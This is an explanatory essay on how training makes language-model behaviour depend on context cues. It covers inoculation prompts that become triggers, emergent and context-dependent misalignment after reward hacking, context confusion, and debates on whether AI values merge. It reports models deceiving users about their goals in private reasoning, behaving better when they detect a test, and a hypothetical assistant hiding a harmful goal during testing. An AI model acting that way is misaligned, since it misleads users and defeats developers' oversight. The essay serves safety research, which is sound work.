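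Developers sometimes add a constant cue on purpose. In *inoculation prompting*, they begin the training examples with a statement that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it when they deploy the model. This is meant to make fine-tuning less likely to worsen the model's character, because an assistant following the instruction can write insecure code without any change in character.

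It often works on ordinary tests. But the statement is present in every training example, so gradient descent can make the new behaviour depend on the statement, just as it can make honesty depend on F. The model then looks good without the statement partly because nothing triggers the new behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" statement, then tested which system prompts would trigger misaligned answers. The statement itself did, as expected of a prompt that calls for such answers. More surprisingly, so did "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a truthful assistant". Up to 31% of answers were misaligned, depending on the prompt. The benign prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

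Another of their datasets mixes 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions with that instruction. When the researchers added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example, most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler in 1% of answers or fewer. Adding the same sentence to the test prompts raised the rate to nearly 100%. The models also called themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers when the prompt told them never to adopt any unexpected characters.

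A gate that depends on a single direction would behave like this if the direction represents something like "talk of playing characters", which both instructions contain. With a different inoculation prompt, though, only that prompt and its paraphrases brought the persona back. Results also varied a lot between training runs, so it is hard to predict which prompts will open a gate.

Such triggers matter less when a model learns from its own answers. In one experiment, the inoculation prompt was an instruction to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Under that prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. In a similar experiment with a longer prompt, the difference was much larger for DeepSeek-V3.1 (2.1% and 18.4%) but negligible for Qwen3-32B (15.1% and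 16.1%).

One would expect some reduction, because a model that already writes such answers under the prompt has little left to learn, so training ties less new behaviour to the prompt. In DeepSeek-V3.1, conditional misalignment mostly increased as the training answers became less probable under the original model, which fits this explanation. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced conditional misalignment, perhaps because the reasoning can mention that the user wants a wrong answer, which further excuses giving one.

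### Switches in production-style training

All of these experiments used small fine-tuning datasets designed to contain a cue. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found something similar in a much more realistic training pipeline. The models in that pipeline had learned *reward hacking*, earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this *context-dependent misalignment*.

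The obvious explanation is that the safety training covered one context and changed behaviour mainly there, but a model with a single goal could behave the same way. Evans told Qureshi in the interview that the model from this work sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful. A model that pursued reward in both contexts would have learned that chat required polite behaviour, and only its estimate of which behaviour earns reward would differ between the contexts.

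MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Their tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they couldn't show whether that prompt had become a trigger. However, the models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, both of which reduced conditional misalignment in the smaller experiments.

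This kind of switching can also occur without misalignment. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary habits that appear in the wrong context. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. The datasets also have incidental features, such as formatting or vocabulary, that a model can learn to use as cues for those behaviours. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 5+8=13?" and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

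For Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data, Murray and colleagues could trace such habits to their sources:

- The model sometimes answered formally worded questions with computer code nobody had asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of these cases come from a single coding dataset.
- In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. Most of its answers used an algebra program that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to new problems, without changing their content, increased the model's use of the program by 50% and lowered its accuracy.
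- About 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims in questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" It then also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

The LaTeX habit persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, even though the habit made the model less accurate. Murray and colleagues also showed that the examples about inventions caused the false denials. When they removed those examples, or added ones in the same format in which the reply accepted a true claim, the denials became rarer.

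These habits, such as the response to the word "elucidate", are reflexes rather than motivations. They are also probably less common in normal use than some of the paper's figures might suggest, because the researchers used an automated search to find prompts that cause failures. But they are good evidence that training can produce gates nobody intended, including gates on features unrelated to the task.

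Published evaluations have found that several recent models can often tell a test from real use and sometimes behave better when they think they are being tested, which matters a great deal for safety. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models covertly broke rules less often when their reasoning showed awareness of a test than when it didn't.

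A simple gate could produce this, since safety training and safety tests use similar prompts. A single goal combined with a belief about who is watching could also produce it. The two causes would need different remedies. More realistic training scenarios might remove a gate triggered by test-like prompts, but they might also teach a strategic model to recognise tests better.

The same ambiguity can arise without a test. Evans mentioned that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This could be a switch triggered by the company's name, or the effect of a constant preference for Anthropic.

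### When behaviour leaks into the wrong context

The models described so far changed their behaviour in response to features that their developers would have preferred them to ignore. Models can also fail to switch when they should. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were appropriate in context. One set of 1,000 examples included advice on selecting farm animals by sex. Another encouraged researchers to keep and share their data. A third described dangerous actions factually, such as animals jumping from cliffs.

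They then tested the models where the same behaviour would be wrong. On questions about gender equality among people, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. On questions about private data, such as what a mobile app should do with its users' information, it rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. On questions about people's physical safety, the share rose from 6–7% to 17–18% in the two Qwen models, while in the two Llama models it started above 20% and rose by about six percentage points.

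The researchers call this *context confusion*. It stayed mostly within the matching subject, unlike emergent misalignment, so training on livestock had little effect on standard tests of general misalignment. The directions associated with misalignment in the three domains were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the models weren't using a common concept of evil.

All four models must be able to distinguish cattle from job applicants, and a gate on that distinction would need very few weights, but the models often didn't use one. Bakman and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the test and training questions. Each test question closely followed the structure of a training question, and the original models represented the two almost as similarly as they represented two training questions. A weight update that changes how a model handles one question therefore changes how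 it handles the other in much the same way.

They tested this explanation by subtracting the average representation of the test questions from the model's activations during fine-tuning. In most cases, much less of the behaviour leaked. The models also learned the training answers somewhat less well, which may account for part of the reduction.

Saxena's experiment and this one both kept a feature constant throughout training, but with very different results. Asking for tags makes a prompt look quite unlike an ordinary question, and the model gave the bad advice almost only when the prompt asked for them. Replacing a herd with a workforce changes a few words in a familiar kind of question, and the behaviour leaked from one context to the other. How prominent a feature is in the network's activations therefore seems to matter more than how few bits it takes to specify. In the honesty example,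 an F such as "the user writes in English" might produce a fairly sharp gate, while "the user could check this answer" might produce a leaky one.

A few contrasting examples in the training data can help a model limit a behaviour to the right context. Adding about 50 appropriate answers about private information to the 1,000 privacy training examples returned misalignment to the original models' level, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. Showing a model a few appropriate answers in the prompt also nearly eliminated misalignment in most cases, so fine-tuning had not destroyed the models' ability to tell the contexts apart.

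The figures are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the researchers designed the test questions to resemble the training data. Paraphrasing the questions reduced the leak but did not remove it. The researchers also found a smaller effect with 391 examples from Dolly, a widely used public dataset. One of these examples asks which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. The matching test question asks which group of job applicants to avoid if one doesn't want an unreliable employee.

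### Why dilution works on some data and not on other data

The experiments on mixed data seem to conflict. Models trained on bad medical advice became broadly misaligned even when five-sixths of the data was good advice on other subjects. But when GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, making a tenth of the data benign chat was enough for it to look almost perfectly aligned on ordinary questions.

The medical effect may have lasted partly because it was stronger to begin with. With medical data alone, about 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with about 20% for insecure code in GPT-4o. But a factor of two seems too small to explain why the medical effect survived sixfold dilution while the insecure-code effect nearly disappeared after a tenth of the data changed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment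 than others. A diluted medical dataset might still contain enough of these examples, but that would explain the difference only if the insecure-code dataset contained fewer.

Models may also learn to separate code from chat more easily than bad medical advice from good financial advice. Code and chat look very different, and the standard test questions are chat, so they fall clearly on the benign side. Bad medical advice and good financial advice have much the same form, and a general question resembles both. This explanation agrees with the results on context confusion. Saxena's models also confined bad medical advice to contexts with a conspicuous tag, so it is possible to contain medical content.

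The recipes are a problem for this explanation because poisonous and safe ones had the same form, yet GPT-4o was misaligned only on sea-themed questions. But the standard questions don't ask for recipes, so they may have been too different from the harmful examples to be affected much anyway. And GPT-4.1 did show some misalignment on questions without the sea theme.

The type of benign data may matter, since the medical experiments used good advice and the code experiments used general chat. One experiment offers some support for this. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad computer security advice mixed with chat, and the model seemed aligned until a question ended with a request to explain things to a complete beginner. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat to harmful medical, financial and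 sports data did not remove misalignment, and that the choice of harmful data mattered far more than the mixing.

The models also differ in size. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 685 billion parameters, while the medical experiments used much smaller open models. A more capable model may represent the difference between two contexts more clearly, which would make a gate easier to learn. But the newer GPT-4.1 separated the contexts less cleanly than GPT-4o did, and Evans said in the interview that researchers don't yet understand well how emergent misalignment changes with model strength.

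Some apparent gates could also be a side effect of weakening what the model learned. Suppose a model misbehaves when the strength of what it learned, multiplied by the prompt's similarity to the training data, exceeds a threshold. Halving the strength could then bring ordinary questions below the threshold while questions about code stayed above it, without the model learning a new gate.

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) found a similar pattern after diluting the weights instead of the data. The researchers blended four misaligned models with an unrelated benign adapter, and broad misalignment faded before the narrow behaviour the models had learned in training. The same effect could partly explain the results for heavily diluted data. It doesn't explain the model trained on 90% insecure code, because removing a tenth of the harmful examples should hardly weaken the effect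 of the rest.

Dilution may also keep a change out of the model's answers while leaving it detectable inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a feature associated with a "toxic persona" becomes more active when as little as 5% of the code or health data is incorrect. If that holds for these mixtures too, code and medical advice might push a model in the same direction but differ in how easily ordinary questions bring the change out.

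A prominent contrast between the harmful and benign data seems the best single explanation, but the question remains open because the experiments differ in model, harmful data, benign data and training method. Training one model on both kinds of harmful data, with the same benign chat in the same proportions, would at least show whether the data are responsible.

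## Whether contextual motivations merge as systems become more capable

Some researchers accept that an AI system may start out with the situation-triggered motivations that shard theory describes, but expect a few broad goals to replace them as the system becomes more capable. If these researchers are right, the gates in today's models are a poor guide to the motivations of later models.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, calls this process value systematization. *Value systematization* defines it as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader values. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they began treating Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example with values is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

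Systematization involves a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving the agent's existing values and goals. Utilitarianism is very simple, but it requires people to give up some strong intuitions, so it appeals mostly to those who care much more about simplicity than conservatism. People also systematize unevenly, often looking for a principle behind their moral judgements but rarely behind their taste in food.

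Ngo suggests several ways an AI system's contextual motivations could merge. Gradient descent might simplify values the way it simplifies solutions in grokking. Developers might reward a system for describing its intentions before it acts, which would favour intentions that are quick to explain. The system might also reason about how to trade off its goals in a new situation, and training could then build its conclusions into the weights.

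In the honesty example, the assistant might come to treat honesty and flattery as two ways of winning approval, which would give it a reason to avoid being checked even if its answers stayed the same. Ngo makes a similar point about shards. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty is only a means, and start lying whenever it is useful. He doesn't think systematization is always harmful, though. For example, obedience and human morality might merge into doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

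Training can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. If a system values resources in general and is then trained where money is the only resource, valuing only money earns the same reward. The broader value could then disappear if the narrower one is simpler to represent.

Ngo acknowledges that all this is speculative. He also expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and data and so need simplicity more. The earlier estimates for gates support this view. If a gate takes about 42 bits to describe, merging two habits frees almost none of a large network's capacity, so any strong pressure to merge probably comes from conflicts between values or from new situations that the old values don't cover.

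### How heuristics could become goals

Thane Ruthenis gives a more detailed account in *Value Formation*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Training first produces shallow heuristics. Each one responds to some part of the agent's picture of the world and recommends an action with a certain strength.
2. The environment is too complex for fixed rules, so training adds a general-purpose search that takes a goal and finds a plan for it, much like Wentworth's problem-solving routine.
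3. Training can't simply point the search at reward. The agent may have no concept of what determines its reward, and bypassing the heuristics would discard everything they encode about how to act. The heuristics therefore control the search at first.
4. The search studies the heuristics, partly by running them on imagined situations, and works out what each one tends to achieve. These are the agent's contextual goals.
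5. The search combines the contextual goals into fewer, broader ones. Ruthenis calls this value compilation, and expects it to happen while the agent is running, without any help from gradient descent.

Two contextual goals can merge if together they control some further quantity. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows. He concludes that he really values high status, and would then happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. Two goals stay separate if the agent finds nothing that connects them, as with a taste in fruit and an opinion on the Oxford comma. If two goals conflict, the agent weighs them by strength, and a goal that always loses may stop having any influence.

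The result depends on the order of events. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, and lives where they are rare, may decide that they like spiders. After moving somewhere with many spiders, the person discovers a fear of them and settles on liking spiders from a distance. If they had felt all three reactions equally from the start, they might have ended up fairly neutral about spiders.

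Ruthenis thinks merging motivations helps a system because pursuing one of two contradictory goals undoes progress on the other, checking a long list of goals takes time, and a broad goal still applies when the familiar triggers are missing. But he allows that some heuristics could block merging. This is how he explains deontologists, people who follow moral rules even when breaking them would have better consequences.

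The final step is the hardest to accept. A well-informed agent could probably find one goal that summarises all its habits, such as earning reward, but it wouldn't necessarily adopt that goal.

### Why an agent would give up its old values

Turner found Ruthenis's account too abstract and repeatedly asked for concrete cases. For instance, he asked what combining all the contextual goals would produce in a network with one shard for diamonds and another for eating ice cream. He also saw no reason why the heuristics should lose control of the search. He thought the search probably develops because heuristics use it.

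Ruthenis answered with the example of someone camping in a forest who hears crunching sounds at night and becomes alert without knowing why. The camper can reflect on this reaction and turn it into a rule, teach the rule to a child, and choose campsites away from waterfalls that would drown out the sounds. The camper can then see that the rule serves to avoid ambushes by predators, and start paying attention to strange smells as well. Ruthenis extended the same reasoning to avoiding death, then to human prosperity, and eventually to one goal that covers everything.

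He also conceded that a collection of shards would probably not want to do this. He now thinks training builds in the tendency, because an agent that pursued reward directly could construct whatever heuristics it needed and so do at least as well as any fixed collection of them.

The first steps of the camping example are convincing because each makes existing knowledge easier to use. But the camper can adopt a broader goal for planning without giving up the narrower one, and nothing in the example would make someone stop caring about ice cream. By Ruthenis's own rules, the two shards in Turner's question stay separate unless the agent finds something that both serve.

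One commenter on Ngo's essay, who had proposed an almost identical theory and then abandoned it, turned this into a general objection. If an agent cares about X, Y and Z, discovering that W summarises them gives it no reason to care about W instead. It might use W to plan quickly, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. The drive to systematize would itself have to be a value strong enough to "crush the object-level values". In the abandoned theory, training builds in this drive so that a newly developed planner has something to aim for. The commenter still found this plausible but thought it was enough to offer a simpler explanation, that people use broad values as shortcuts and gradually forget that they were only shortcuts.

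Ngo replied that the old values are often too poorly defined to keep as they are. Two moral rules can conflict, and a rule against lying doesn't determine what counts as a lie. He thinks a highly capable mind would notice that parts of its thinking don't make sense and correct them. The commenter answered that people facing such conflicts hesitate and then follow the stronger value. Another participant suggested adding a special case, "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y", and compared this to chess, where experts' rules gain more and more exceptions. Someone else pointed out that in chess all the exceptions serve the single aim of winning.

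An agent can add a special case by adding a gate. If gates take so little capacity, the agent can resolve many conflicts between its motivations this way without merging them. But a special case only settles a conflict the agent has already encountered, while a broad principle can also settle new ones. Merging therefore seems most likely in agents that keep encountering new conflicts and have time to reflect on them. This may include highly capable systems that work independently for long periods.

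### Coherence of stated preferences

The best-known evidence that AI values become more unified with scale comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times in both orders, then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

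P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

matched the choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference in utility into a probability. If the formula also predicts choices that the researchers did not use for fitting, a single ranking describes the model's preferences well.

The predictions improved as models got larger. Larger models also had fewer cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. All of these results come from stated choices about hypothetical outcomes.

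Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, gave similar rankings in seven languages, with altered punctuation and phrasing, and after long passages of software-engineering text. This is some evidence against gates on superficial features of the prompt. Other gates remain possible, because answering questions about hypothetical outcomes is itself one context, and a model could rank outcomes consistently there but behave differently elsewhere.

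The trend with size is also weak evidence that values merge. Ngo and Ruthenis describe one agent whose values change, while Mazeika and colleagues compared different models. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' rankings resemble each other more, and suggest that overlapping pretraining data may be why. A larger model could have learned a more consistent set of opinions from the same text without ever having separate motivations to merge.

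Averaging over the two orders of the options also removes one kind of dependence on context before the researchers measure coherence. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever option came first, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the order-dependent choice as indifference. This is probably right for most such cases, because averaging over the orders made their predictions considerably better.

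Other changes of wording have much larger effects. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B in 4.3% of 1,640 responses to one prompt and in 68.8% of 1,640 responses to a logically equivalent one. The two findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues tried mild rewordings, such as asking which option the model would "select" instead of "prefer", and a ranking of hundreds of outcomes can stay much the same even if many close choices flip. The framing result also comes from a single pair of scenarios.

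*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a more moderate effect of language. Translating 18 value dilemmas into English shifted eight models' answers by an average of about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale and reversed between two and six of the preferred answers. The relations between models stayed largely the same, so a model's ranking may be more stable than its answer to any one dilemma.

A more direct test of context is to ask models what they value in general and then give them concrete cases. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) does this for preferences about morality, risk and fairness, among others. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. It asked the models which of two values mattered more, then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 written dilemmas.

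The agreement between the two rankings depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions, and the researchers excluded those answers, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Under this protocol, agreement correlated with capability at 0.58 across the 16 models that had a capability score. The trend did not appear when models always had to choose a side, or when they could also answer the dilemmas neutrally. In the latter case, agreement was near zero or negative for many models.

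"Depends" is the natural answer for a system whose values vary with context, but a thoughtful person with stable principles might also give it. Neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of each model's answers to the general questions. Mahajan and colleagues reasonably excluded them because they can't be turned into a ranking, so the trend with capability covers only the comparisons in which models chose one option.

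### From choices to actions

In all of these experiments, the models only had to give an answer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The study first fitted seven models' rankings of outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting particular policies. These rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices, so the stated preferences were highly coherent.

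The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcome. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could produce better or worse work on demand:

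| First prompt compared with second prompt | Share of comparisons that the first won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, compared with a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, compared with a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Added appeal to make an effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferred outcomes had little or no effect. The models could write better when the prompt asked them to. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even though the researchers had excluded outright refusals, so they weren't just ignoring what the sponsor would pay for.

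A preference that determines a model's answers in a questionnaire but not the quality of its work is contextual in a fairly strong sense. But the models may instead not have believed in the sponsor, or training may have taught them to put the same effort into any acceptable request. Writing quality is also only one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Stated preferences may therefore influence some behaviour, but a coherent ranking isn't good evidence of a goal that operates everywhere.

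### Systematic and unsystematic errors

If capable systems increasingly pursued one goal, their mistakes should become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call variance divided by total error the *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if all the errors are consistent and 1 if none are.

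The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on real software problems that require many actions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question or task, even though both did about equally well.

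The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was very noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser descending towards a minimum. Larger ones reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

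Part of the effect of size may come from how the measure works. Suppose a model passes a particular software test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Then

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

and the error-incoherence is exactly p. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 60% therefore becomes six times as incoherent by this measure, although it has become more reliable at the task. This arithmetic doesn't explain the finding about longer attempts, because those succeeded about as often as the shorter ones.

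Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe the training objectives for their tasks matched what developers wanted, and they expect bias to dominate where objectives don't match. They also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance, so systems that check and correct their own work may fail more consistently.

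The results have limited bearing on gates. An assistant that always flatters users when F is absent makes the same error each time, so its error-incoherence is 0, as it would be for an assistant with a single bad goal. Variance across repeated attempts at the same task is evidence against any stable motivation, contextual or not. To detect a gate, researchers would have to change the context and see whether the consistent part of the behaviour changes.

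### What tests can predict about new situations

If an assistant has one goal for all situations and does nothing to hide it, its behaviour in tests is good evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The goal is the same in both, and if it is harmful, that should show up in testing wherever it would change the assistant's behaviour. But a capable assistant with a harmful goal might behave well in tests so that its developers don't correct it, which would make good results very weak evidence.

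If the assistant's behaviour is gated, developers can learn from tests about situations that share the tests' features. Suppose F is absent from one in 1,000 real conversations. If developers test the assistant on 1,000 conversations chosen at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one lacks F. If F is absent from one in a million, the chance is only 0.1%, yet a service with ten million conversations a day would have about ten without F daily. Developers can't sample the dangerous situations that concern Carlsmith.

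A change in the gating feature can make a model's behaviour better or worse. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes behaved well on ordinary questions because its harmful behaviour needed a sea-related cue, so the gate limited the harm. But if a model refuses dangerous requests only when it recognises a familiar kind of danger, its gate won't restrain it when the danger is new. Likewise, an honest assistant might begin to flatter users in an unfamiliar situation, while an assistant that learned to grab resources in one game might never try it anywhere else. Each of these gates could need the same few thousand parameters, so their small size is neither reassuring nor alarming in itself.

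If contextual motivations later merge, test results could also become outdated. Ngo suggests that a new situation might trigger the merger, as when a politician thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. In Ruthenis's account, the outcome would also depend on what the system experienced and in what order, so two copies with the same test record could end up with different goals. The merged goal might not affect the system's answers at first. In the honesty example, developers would be more likely to notice it if they gave the assistant opportunities to make its answers harder to check, and repeated this test after further training and after long periods of independent work.
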